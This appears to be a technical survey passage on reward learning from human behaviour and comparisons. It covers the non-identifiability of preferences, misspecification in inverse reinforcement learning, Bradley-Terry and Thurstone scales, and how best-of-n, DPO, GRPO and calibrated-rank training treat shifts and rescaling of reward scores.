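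Scientists usually deal with this kind of freedom by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns any such program into a description of the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. A short instruction also turns a description of the policy into the "fixed routine" explanation, or into the one that rewards whatever the person does, so these two are about as simple as an explanation can be. Replacing p and R with −p and −R lengthens the program by only two minus signs.

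They also argue that the explanation we would accept is considerably more complex, because it has to describe every bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human preferences would have to include the size of that difference.

This last step is the least secure, and the authors state it as a conjecture. If a person's brain really does contain something like goals and a way of pursuing them, the shortest description of the person's behaviour may well go through those goals. The sensible explanation would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones. The argument may also prove too much, since a physicist could replace simple laws with a list of everything that happens, yet we don't conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.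 (A list that long would not be short, of course, which is why it matters whether the sensible explanation helps to compress the behaviour.)

Neither reply deals with the minus signs. "Comparable complexity" allows for a small difference, and under a standard simplicity prior an explanation that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. But the programming language determines whether the right or the wrong explanation is longer, and there is no agreed way to choose a language.

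Armstrong and Mindermann start their own answer from the fact that people judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. Some of the worst cases can be ruled out with quite a weak one, that people get more of what they want than they would by acting at random. This excludes the fixed routine with no preferences, and it excludes −R whenever the person does better than chance by R. It doesn't exclude the reward for doing whatever one does, because a person with that reward always succeeds. To exclude that, we would have to assume that people sometimes make mistakes, and say something about which ones.

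### Which mistakes about the demonstrator matter?

In practice, any behavioural model an observer chooses is at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate work out which errors are harmless. They suppose the observer assumes one model while the data come from another, and ask whether the learned reward function is still equivalent to the true one for its intended use.

An observer who assumes the wrong β still ranks policies correctly. If the true value is 2 and the observer assumes 1, every inferred advantage is twice as large as it should be, and positive scaling doesn't change the ranking. The same is true of the weight α for entropy-maximising agents. In both models, a wrong value for this parameter is the only error that always leaves the ranking intact.

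The Boltzmann-rational model works for many more agents if we want only the optimal policy. It recovers that policy for any agent that takes every action sometimes and its best actions most often, whatever the pattern of its mistakes. Entropy-maximising agents don't always meet this condition. An observer who mistook the agent in the two-room example for a Boltzmann-rational one would conclude that the second room contained the better exit.

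In Skalse and Abate's analysis, assuming that the agent is optimal leaves no room for error. An optimal policy contains just enough information to recover the set of optimal policies.

A wrong discount rate is a more serious problem. At the fork, an agent with γ = 0.9 takes the short path, which pays 5, because the reward of 6 at the end of the long path is worth only 4.86 to it. Suppose an observer wrongly assumes that γ is 0.99 and knows everything else except the size of that last reward, x. To explain the behaviour, x must satisfy 0.99² × x = 4.86, so the observer infers a reward of 4.96. The observer then concludes that the agent likes the end of the long path less than the end of the short one, when the agent is only impatient.

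A patient assistant (γ = 0.99) that uses this reward will take the short path. By the true reward, the long path would be worth 5.88 to it, so it chooses wrongly. But if the assistant only has to imitate the person, the short path is correct, because the person would take it too.

Skalse and Abate prove that no error in the discount rate is small enough to be safe in general, as long as actions affect what happens next. The cause is again potential shaping. The data don't determine the potentials, and large potentials can magnify a tiny error. This is a worst-case result. In the example, where we allowed only one reward to vary, assuming 0.91 instead of 0.9 would have given 5.87 instead of 6. But psychologists have found that people's discounting isn't exponential, so the error may be large.

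The same holds for errors about the transition probabilities, including errors about what the agent believes. Suppose a driver takes a back road because they think the bridge is closed. An observer who assumes the driver knows it's open will conclude that the driver likes back roads.

Small errors in the observed policy can matter too. With β = 1, an agent with rewards of 0.001 and 0 for two actions chooses the first action 50.025 per cent of the time. If we swap the rewards, that falls to 49.975 per cent. The two agents have opposite preferences, but it would take millions of observations to tell them apart. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) warns, based on results like this, that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Its proof for small errors in the policy relies on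 agents that are almost indifferent between all policies, though, and the paper acknowledges that such agents may be rare.

Experimental results are less bleak than the worst-case theorems. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study that tested inverse reinforcement learning with many models of human bias from psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

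## What kind of scale does a model fitted to human comparisons have?

Under the usual assumptions, a reward model fitted to human comparisons puts the responses to each prompt on a difference scale, and each prompt has its own zero. The unit of these scales is their least secure part because it comes from an assumption about the noise in people's choices.

Two statistical models can turn the choices of annotators, the people who compare the responses, into scores. L. L. Thurstone published the first in 1927, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the other in 1952. (Researchers now fit Thurstone's model to the choices of language models as well.)

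### From choices to scores

Thurstone assumed that the apparent value of a thing varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution. An annotator chooses response a over response b whenever a happens to look better at that moment. Write μ for a response's average apparent value and σ for the size of its noise. The difference between two independent normal quantities is also normal, so

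P(a over b) = N([μ(a) − μ(b)] / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where N(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In the simplest version, Case V, every response has the same σ. If σ is 1 and a is better than b by 1, annotators choose a about 76 per cent of the time.

Bradley and Terry's model gives each response a positive strength v:

P(a over b) = v(a) / [v(a) + v(b)]

Suppes and Zinnes show that such strengths exist exactly when the odds multiply. If a beats b three times out of four (odds of 3 to 1) and b beats c four times out of five (4 to 1), then a must beat c with odds of 12 to 1, or about 92 per cent of the time. If we give c a strength of 1, b must have a strength of 4 and a must have 12. We chose only c's strength freely, so the strengths form a ratio scale.

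Reward models use the logarithm of the strength, r = log v, which turns the formula into

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(a) − r(b)])

Because the strengths form a ratio scale, their logarithms form a difference scale, just as the logarithms of masses do. Suppes and Zinnes also derive interval scales and other kinds of scale from the same comparisons by changing the formula that links scores to choices. They think these formulas can be chosen only for convenience, although they would want strong psychological reasons for adding a parameter that the data do not require.

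### Each prompt has its own zero

For a prompt x and two responses y and y′, the probability of choosing y depends only on the difference in their scores, r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Adding a prompt-dependent shift b(x) to the scores of all responses to x doesn't change this difference, so the probability stays the same.

Suppose two answers to a coding question score 3 and 1, and two answers to a medical question score 8 and 7. Adding 100 to both coding scores changes none of the predicted choices. Comparing a medical score with a coding score is therefore not meaningful, but we can meaningfully say that the gap between the coding answers is twice the gap between the medical ones, as long as the noise is the same for both questions.

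*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, explains that a set of comparisons gives all the items a single zero only if a chain of comparisons connects them. No annotator compares an answer about code with an answer about medicine, so no chain connects answers to different prompts. A trained reward model still gives each prompt a zero, but that zero comes from the network and its training procedure, not from the annotators' choices.

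### The unit comes from the noise

In Thurstone's model, a gap of 1 with σ = 1 leads to the same choices as a gap of 2 with σ = 2. Doubling all the scores therefore has the same effect on choices as halving the noise, and we cannot tell from choices alone which has happened. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) notes the same problem for a Bradley-Terry model that combines several rewards, and removes it by requiring the weights on the rewards to add up to 1.

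Most reward models fix the size of the noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a more general model of noisy rewards, partly by assuming that the noise has a scale of 1. A score gap of 1 then means that annotators choose the higher-scoring response 73 per cent of the time. If we instead treat the size of the noise as unknown, the unit is arbitrary and the scores form an interval scale. Suppes and Zinnes state both results for Case V.

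The assumed shape of the noise also affects the relative sizes of the gaps in score between responses. Suppose one response wins 75 per cent of its comparisons with a rival, and a response to another prompt wins 99 per cent of its own. The second gap is 4.2 times the first under the Bradley-Terry formula, but only 3.4 times under Thurstone's. With enough responses to one prompt, we could do without either formula. If larger gaps always lead to more frequent wins, the win frequencies put the gaps in order, and Suppes and Zinnes show that such an ordering can fix an interval scale. But *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* points out that most preference datasets contain only one comparison of any two responses, so they don't provide these frequencies.

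All of this assumes that the noise is the same for every response. In Thurstone's Case III, each response has its own σ, and Suppes and Zinnes show by example that the resulting scale is weaker than an interval scale. Responses with average values of 1, 2 and 5 and noise variances of 1, 2 and 3 have the same choice probabilities as responses with average values of 1, 2 and 6 and variances of about 0.18, 2.82 and 6.07. The gap between the second and third values is three times the gap between the first and second in one case, and four times in the other.

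*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) compares the usual practice to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. Some prompts are harder to judge than others, so the same score gap may mean different things on different prompts. Sun suggests that a reward model could learn how much noise each response produces, but the Case III example shows that this extra freedom has a drawback.

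### When the noise depends on the pair

Annotators may also find some differences easier to notice than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by multiplying the true gap between two responses by an attention factor, which can be different for every pair. The annotators' choices determine only the product of the gap and the factor. If an annotator chooses one response 55 per cent of the time, the true gap could be 0.2 with an attention factor of 1, or 10 with a factor of 0.02. The responses are almost equally good in the first case, but in the second, one is much worse in a way that is hard to see, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer.

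Uneven attention can reverse the ranking. In an example of Xing's, three responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent, and B to C 88 per cent, because C's faults are obvious next to B. The majority is right about every pair. But if each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the responses by their total number of wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 120 and B wins 128, so the model ranks B first.

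We can detect this particular failure because the odds do not multiply as they should. Odds of 1.5 to 1 for A over B and about 7.4 to 1 for B over C would imply 11 to 1 for A over C, but the actual odds are 1.5 to 1. Xing applied this kind of test to 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two chatbots. The votes departed from the Bradley-Terry pattern by more than chance would explain (p = 0.008), so no single list of scores fits them exactly.

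The departure was small, though, and counting ties as half a win weakened the evidence to p = 0.06. The votes also came from many people and prompts, which could produce the same pattern without any lapses of attention. A single score seems a reasonable approximation for ranking chatbots. This is less reassuring about individual responses, because uneven attention can distort their scores without breaking the multiplication rule. For example, if annotators systematically like a familiar format, the odds can still multiply perfectly while the scores partly measure the format.

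### What comparisons without noise leave open

If annotators never made mistakes, their choices would reveal only how they rank the options. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026) studies this case and contrasts it with models in which how often annotators choose one option over another depends on the difference in value between them, so that repeated choices can reveal the size of that difference.

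Skalse and colleagues work out the difference for reward functions, assuming unlimited data and a known noise level. Their annotators compare either whole courses of events or fragments, which can be a single step or even empty.

| What the annotator compares | With Bradley-Terry noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments | Determines the reward of every possible step exactly | Always leaves positive scaling open, and in some environments any increasing change that keeps zero at zero |
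| Whole courses from a starting state | Leaves only shaping with the same potential in every starting state | Leaves that shaping and positive scaling open, and perhaps more |

(Except in the first row, the rewards for steps that the agent can never reach are also free, and in the first row the rewards for impossible steps are.)

Noisy comparisons of fragments are so informative because an empty fragment has a return of 0. When an annotator compares it with a single step, the log odds of choosing the step equal its reward times the known noise parameter β, so the zero of the scale is no longer arbitrary. For noiseless comparisons of whole courses, Skalse and colleagues prove that these changes are undetectable but leave open whether any others are.

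The theorem about noisy comparisons of whole courses also explains the prompt-dependent shift, if we treat a prompt as a starting state and a response as a single step that ends the episode. In the theorem, annotators compare courses from different starting states, so all of these states must have the same potential. Chatbot annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have a different potential. Shaping then shifts all the scores for a prompt by the same constant, which can differ between prompts.

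When actions have uncertain results, human comparisons without noise can leave even the best policy undetermined. As in the example of the film and the concert, two sets of utilities can rank outcomes in the same order but lead to opposite choices between a sure outcome and a gamble.

As with Boltzmann-rational agents, the information that noisy choices give beyond the ranking of options depends on the exact form of the noise. If an annotator made mistakes at the same rate however much two options differed in value, their choices would reveal only the ranking.

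### A spelling fix and a medical error

Even perfectly measured choice frequencies might not reflect how much an improvement matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* compares two pairs of responses in which annotators would choose the better response almost every time. In the first pair, the responses are identical except that the worse one has an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, the better response gives accurate health information and the worse one gives dangerous medical advice. The Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large.

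The error comes from Thurstone's assumption that the noise in the two responses is independent. When two responses share nearly all their text, anything that makes an annotator overrate one also makes them overrate the other. The noise cancels, so even a tiny advantage is enough to win every time. Choice frequency measures how reliably people notice that one response is better, which is not always how much better they think it is. Sen similarly objected to Harsanyi that a scale predicting choices between gambles need not measure how good the outcomes are.

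*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses how quickly people choose as additional evidence of preference strength, because faster choices often indicate stronger preferences. Some people are generally faster than others, so the method ranks the strength of choices only within groups, such as choices by the same annotator. Such a ranking orders differences in utility, and under suitable assumptions it determines utility up to a positive affine transformation. In simulations, the method matched a Bradley-Terry model with 61 to 83 per cent as much data.

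Xing found some support for this approach in an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference in closeness was largest, whereas a single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference. But the participants' sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold, so if we inferred each person's scale from their choices, the scales' units would differ by up to a factor of six.

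Developers can also ask for graded answers such as "slightly better" and "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) estimates how large a score gap has to be before people move from one answer to the next, so the grades do not have to be equally spaced. The resulting models predicted the grade to within one level about 85 per cent of the time.

### Preferences over whole models

A developer has to choose between language models, not single responses, and training that improves a model's answers to some prompts can make its answers to others worse. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons while they trained a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. The average fit improved, but the model fit 27 per cent of the comparisons worse at the end than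 at the start.

They prove that no algorithm can always make these trade-offs correctly if it knows only which response is better on each prompt. Suppose model 1 answers a medical question better and model 2 writes a better poem. Two developers agree about this, but one cares more about the medical question and prefers model 1, while the other cares more about the poem and prefers model 2. Their comparisons are identical no matter how many they collect, so any algorithm must give both developers the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them.

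The theorem assumes noiseless labels. With Bradley-Terry noise and enough repetition, the two developers could make the same choices at different frequencies, and an algorithm could use that difference. The case against ordinary preference data therefore also depends on the spelling example, which gives a reason to doubt that these frequencies measure importance.

Whitfill and Slocum also determine how unique a reward is when it represents preferences over whole models. Assume these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Two reward functions then represent the same preferences if and only if

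r₁(x, y) = a·r₂(x, y) + b(x)

with a greater than zero. We have already seen why the total values of models can differ only by a positive affine transformation. It follows that r₁ − a·r₂, added up over all prompts, is the same for every model. If we change a model's response to one prompt and leave the rest alone, this total must not change, so r₁ − a·r₂ has the same value for every response to that prompt. That value is b(x).

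Each prompt still has its own zero, but a single number a sets the unit for all of them. If we knew only someone's preferences over lotteries of responses to each prompt separately, we could rescale each prompt by a different factor. Preferences over whole models remove this freedom because they include trade-offs between prompts. If fixing a medical answer is worth 100 and improving the style of two other answers is worth 0.2 each, we should prefer the medical fix, even though it improves only one of the three answers.

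### Does money supply the missing unit?

To measure such trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators to state the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgments, each of which took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than an ordinary comparison. They then trained models to match the stated amounts.

A model trained this way predicted the amounts in held-out examples with a mean squared error 55.92 per cent lower than a model trained on comparisons alone. The amounts must therefore contain some consistent information that the comparisons lack, but this doesn't show that they measure importance correctly. Whitfill and Slocum also report that the amounts don't follow the logistic distribution they expect from the Bradley-Terry model. This evidence seems weaker, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes logistic noise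 around each gap but doesn't restrict how the gaps vary from pair to pair.

The most relevant experiment asked annotators which of two models they preferred overall. The models differed on only three prompts, so people could compare them directly. Training on payments selected the preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, and training on comparisons did so in 83 per cent. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92 and 33 per cent. (They add up to more than 100 because either choice counted as correct when the annotator was indifferent.)

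In a simulation that used a reward model as the annotator, training on the exact reward gaps gave a 50 per cent higher average reward than training on comparisons. This is less surprising, since the algorithm received noiseless measurements of the quantity it was supposed to increase. The table shows the results of full training on the human data.

| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on payments |
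|---|---|---|
| Prefers the better response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, a test against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on payments does better where more is at stake and worse on style, as the theory predicts. But most of the differences are small, the paper reports no significance tests for them, and scores on factual benchmarks hardly changed. The results also depended on how far training let the model move from its starting point. With a looser limit, the payment-weighted scores were 47.2 and 75.6 per cent.

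Money can serve as a common unit only if an extra dollar is worth the same to a person whatever they are already paying, as Whitfill and Slocum assume. This is plausible for a few dollars, but someone's answer about a life-threatening error may depend more on their savings than on how bad the error is. The annotators also paid nothing, although Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that stated and actual payments tend not to differ much. Finally, preferences over whole models depend on how often each prompt comes up, which an annotator pricing one response has no reason to consider.

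The larger difficulty is that the final numbers are no longer in dollars. To make the annotators comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation. They justify this by the uniqueness theorem, which allows a reward function to be multiplied by a positive constant. But the theorem allows only one constant for all prompts, and they used a different one for each annotator. Suppose two annotators have the same values, but one judges medical answers, with amounts that vary by about $20, and the other judges small edits, with amounts that vary by about $1. After the division, a $20 improvement in the first batch counts the same as a $1 improvement in the second.

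Each training example came from only one annotator, so the conversion could not be checked on shared examples. A separate test found about 67 per cent agreement between annotators. For some of the data, annotators estimated how many times more valuable an improvement was than a reference improvement, instead of valuing it in money.

Unlike ordinary comparisons, the payments directly show how much a single annotator values an improvement on one prompt relative to an improvement on another. They do not establish whether one person's unit can equal another's.

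### Is there a preference to measure?

Every scale in this section assumes that annotators have preferences and that their answers express them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often false. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and psychologists have found that people often construct a preference when asked, so the question's wording affects their answer.

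Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in two datasets of numerical ratings. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another person rated the harm of two requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems as 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in wording. When the same annotator rated two prompts that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7 per cent of cases.

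These errors did not cancel out. Less consistent annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average, and removing them reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The rating scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would produce better reward models. Because the data are ratings, they do not show how often people would reverse a direct choice between two responses, which may be an easier task.

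The Bradley-Terry model allows for inconsistent choices. If somebody chooses a over b 75 per cent of the time, the model represents this as a modest preference for a. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the person is weighing real considerations that come to mind on different occasions, but they object that the model treats other kinds of inconsistency in the same way. An annotator who has no view and picks at random produces a score gap of zero, as does one who has thought carefully and finds the responses equally good. Adding noise parameters for each annotator or prompt would not separate these two cases.

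A scale needs a relation for its numbers to represent, but the fitting procedure produces scores for any set of choices, including random ones. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction, so the model's scores have a difference scale by construction, but that doesn't mean the annotators' values do. If people's choices depend on the wording or order of the responses, the scores describe how people choose under those conditions, and a different layout could produce a different scale.

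Repeating questions would catch many of these problems, but not all. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, comforting. Both can be consistent, and each set of choices can have a good scale, but the two scales measure different things. Even checking for consistency by repeating questions is rarely possible at present, because annotators seldom answer the same question twice in widely used preference datasets.

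## Do training and selection methods respect these equivalences?

Most methods give the same result when a constant that depends only on the prompt is added to the reward. This is fortunate, because annotators' choices don't determine that constant. The methods differ much more in how they treat the reward's scale. Some, including a popular way of training models to reason, discard it, so a trivial improvement can count as much as a vital one.

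### Choosing among finished responses

Best-of-n selection involves no training. It draws n responses to a prompt from a language model, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*). Only the order of the scores matters, so we can apply any strictly increasing function to them, even a different one for each prompt, without changing which response is selected.

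This affects how one should judge a reward model. Huang and colleagues measure its error by the average squared difference between its scores and the true rewards, and they prove that best-of-n can then fall short of the best achievable result. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object that doubling every score changes the squared error but none of the choices. They instead measure how often the reward model misorders two typical responses, and they judge best-of-n by its win rate, which is how often the chosen response beats an ordinary one. By these standards best-of-n is optimal if n is well chosen. Both papers agree that if n is too large, best-of-n tends to pick responses that score well because of the reward model's mistakes. The two results are compatible because a low rate of ordering errors doesn't guarantee a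 high average true reward. Which standard to use therefore depends on whether the true reward contains information beyond how it ranks responses.

Developers also use reward models to filter training data, keeping the highest-scoring responses from a pool that covers many prompts. A prompt-dependent shift matters here, since adding 100 to every score for one prompt would put all its responses at the top. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested the effect of removing such shifts from the scores of six reward models. They subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt, then kept the top 30 per cent of the pool. People had rated the responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4.

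Responses selected by the original scores had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for responses selected at random. Subtracting the averages lowered this rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points, although it left the ranking within every prompt unchanged. Three of the six models had learned only from comparisons, which do not determine the zeros, yet their selections lost 0.15 to 0.33 points. Their zeros must therefore have contained useful information. Perhaps this is because a single network scores every prompt, so features that mark a good answer to one prompt also raise scores on others. The practical benefit is uncertain, because in a preliminary test Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no difference between language models fine-tuned on the two selections.

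### Training with a penalty for change

When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually penalise the language model for moving away from a reference model, normally the one they started with. The objective is the average score minus a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the reference model's.

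To find the optimum, suppose we move a little probability from response y′ to response y. At the optimum this can't help, so the gain in score must equal the extra penalty:

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = β[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x))]

Here π is the trained model and π_ref the reference model. Solving for π gives the formula that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

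π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

A prompt-dependent shift b(x) multiplies the right-hand side by exp(b(x)/β) for every response to the prompt. This factor cancels because the probabilities must sum to 1. The optimum therefore depends only on the differences between scores on the same prompt, which are exactly what the Bradley-Terry model determines. In DPO, Rafailov and colleagues choose β log(π/π_ref) from the reward functions that differ only by such a shift. This choice lets them fit the language model directly to the comparisons.

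Multiplying the scores by a has the same effect as dividing β by a, because exp(ar/β) = exp(r/(β/a)). Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their scores are 3 and 1. With β = 1, the trained model gives the better answer 88 per cent of the time. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change this figure, but doubling them raises it to 98 per cent, as halving β would.

β is in the same unit as the reward, so a developer who replaces one reward model with another and keeps the old β may change the strength of the penalty without knowing it. The unit of a reward model comes from an assumption about annotators' noise, so β has no meaning without that assumption.

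### Dividing by the spread of a group

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it to avoid training a second network to predict scores. The language model writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, and each response gets an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Replacing r with ar + b multiplies the mean by a and adds b, and multiplies the standard deviation by a. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that both a and b therefore cancel. Because every group belongs to a single prompt, a and b can differ between prompts.

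For preferences over whole models, under Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, each prompt can have its own zero, but all prompts must share one unit. GRPO also gives each prompt its own unit. For example, two prompts might each have two possible answers to which the reference model assigns equal probability. The worse answer contains a spelling mistake on one prompt and dangerous medical advice on the other. The table assumes that β = 1 and that half the answers in each group are good.

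| Prompt | Scores | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | Good answer at the optimum above | Good answer under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 1 and 0.9 | 0.05 | +1 and −1 | 52.5% | 85.4% |
| Medical | 10 and 0 | 5 | +1 and −1 | 99.995% | 85.4% |

The last column uses a formula from Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, for the policy at which GRPO settles when groups are large. With two possible answers, that policy depends on β, on the reference model and on which answer scores higher, but not on the size of the gap. (GRPO's penalty has a different form, so the last two columns are not comparable with each other. The point is that the two rows of the last column are equal.)

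With a weak penalty this may do little harm. At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun cite as a default setting in one widely used library, the formula gives the good answer about 99.96 per cent of the time on both prompts. The trouble comes when the model can't improve both. Suppose a change to its weights would make the correctly spelt answer 1 percentage point more likely and the safe medical answer half a point less likely. By the original scores, the change is worth

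0.01 × 0.1 − 0.005 × 10 = −0.049

After the division, both gaps are 2, so the change is worth

0.01 × 2 − 0.005 × 2 = +0.01

Training would then make the change, and the model would spell better but give more dangerous advice. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) splits such updates into contributions from pairs of responses and proves that distorting the gaps without changing the order can only rescale a pair's contribution, not change its sign. In the example, the total changes sign even though neither prompt's contribution does.

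How much this loses depends on where the scores came from. If they came from ordinary comparisons, little may be lost, because the gaps for the two improvements may already have been similar. Annotators notice an obvious spelling mistake almost every time. But a developer who had asked annotators how much each improvement was worth to them would be discarding their answers.

The effect of transforming the scores also depends on the size of the group. In a group of two with different scores, the advantages are always +1 and −1, so applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves them unchanged. In larger groups, the relative sizes of the gaps between scores also matter. Changing scores of 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 10 preserves their order but lowers the middle answer's advantage from 0 to −0.59, so training now discourages that answer.

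### Is the division a mistake?

GRPO is mainly used on problems with checkable answers, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every gap is then 1, but dividing by the standard deviation still weights problems differently. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the standard deviation in large groups is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 for a problem it solves half the time and 0.22 for one it solves 5 per cent of the time. A small gain on the harder problem therefore counts 2.3 times as much as an equal gain on the easier one.

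*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a "question-level difficulty bias" and proposes a version, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the division is the only normalisation step that changes the objective. Subtracting the group's mean reward gives the same update, up to a constant factor, as subtracting the average reward of the other responses, which is an unbiased method. With the division, training in large groups increases the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p, where p is the success rate on a problem. Using 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates, they calculate that very easy and very hard problems supply 24.7 per cent of the training signal with the division and 13.9 per cent without it.

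*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a step size that adapts automatically to each prompt. That seems a fair description of the same arithmetic, and it is a good reason to divide if the model can eventually solve every problem, since both objectives are highest when every p is 1. The two objectives have different optima only when improving on one problem makes the model worse at another, as with the spelling and the medical advice.

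The division also causes problems when the scores in a group are nearly equal. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, if the rewards are noisy, the error in a prompt's update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a related failure in agents that got a small bonus at each step based on their own predictions. When every attempt at a task failed, only the bonus varied within the group. The division then cancelled the bonus's coefficient, so making the bonus smaller did not weaken its effect. The bonuses telescoped over an attempt, as in potential shaping, so they could add only a limited amount to the total reward. But the software computed the standard deviation from the rewards of single steps, where the bonuses did not cancel.

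### Replacing scores with ranks

A method can also deliberately keep only the order of the scores. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) replace each score with a calibrated reward, which is the probability that the response would beat a fresh response from the reference model to the same prompt, counting a tie as half a win. A response better than 90 per cent of the reference model's responses gets 0.9. In practice, they estimate this probability from 100 responses per prompt.

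The calibrated reward provably ranks responses in the same order as the original scores. It also stays the same if we apply any strictly increasing function to those scores, because such a function never changes which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher. The function can therefore differ between prompts. A second lemma shows that, if ties are negligible, the calibrated rewards of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any prompt and reward model.

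The reference model determines the gaps between the new numbers. Two responses are far apart if the reference model often writes something that ranks between them. When only two answers are possible, the gap is 0.5 however common each one is, so the spelling mistake and the dangerous advice again count the same. This is right if the aim is to win as many comparisons as possible, because narrow and overwhelming wins add equally to the win rate. Balashankar and colleagues show that training on the calibrated reward, with the usual penalty, is the optimal way to raise the win rate.

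They then reshape the ranks to suit how people will use the model. If the model will answer by best-of-4 selection, its best responses matter most, so they replace the rank u with e^(10u), which makes the step from the 90th to the 100th percentile about 150 times as large as the step from the 40th to the 50th. To protect against attackers who retry until they get a harmful response, they instead use a function that stretches the bottom of the range.

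In tests on Google's PaLM-2 models that had moved equally far from the reference model, plain calibration gave higher win rates than rival methods on two dialogue tasks and about the same as the best rival on summaries. The reshaped versions improved best-of-4 win rates by up to 3 per cent for helpfulness and 8 per cent for summaries, and the gain against repeated attacks was up to 5 per cent. A larger PaLM-2 model judged the responses, and its judgements matched human labels about 77 per cent of the time, so the smaller gains are not strong evidence that people would notice a difference.

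The table lists the changes each method tolerates. The factor a(x) is positive, b(x) is a constant, and both can depend on the prompt.

| Method | Harmless changes to the scores | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | any increasing function, separate for each prompt | the chosen response |
| Selection across prompts | any increasing function, the same for all prompts | the selected set |
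| Training with the penalty | r + b(x) | the optimum |
| Dr. GRPO | r + b(x) | every update |
| GRPO | a(x)·r + b(x) | every update |
| GRPO in groups of two | any increasing function, separate for each prompt | every update |
| Training on calibrated ranks | any increasing function, separate for each prompt | the training reward, and so every update |

### The same optimum by a different path

The last column matters because training never quite reaches the optimum. A change to the scores can leave the optimum unchanged and still alter the path towards it. The simplest case is a prompt-dependent shift. Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability, their scores are 3 and 1, and we train it with the most basic policy gradient method, without a baseline. Sampling the better answer raises its log-odds by half its score, and sampling the worse answer lowers the better answer's log-odds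 by half the worse answer's score. The changes are +1.5 and −0.5, which average 0.5. If we add 100 to both scores, the changes become +51.5 and −50.5. The average is still 0.5, but a single sample now gives almost no information about which answer is better.

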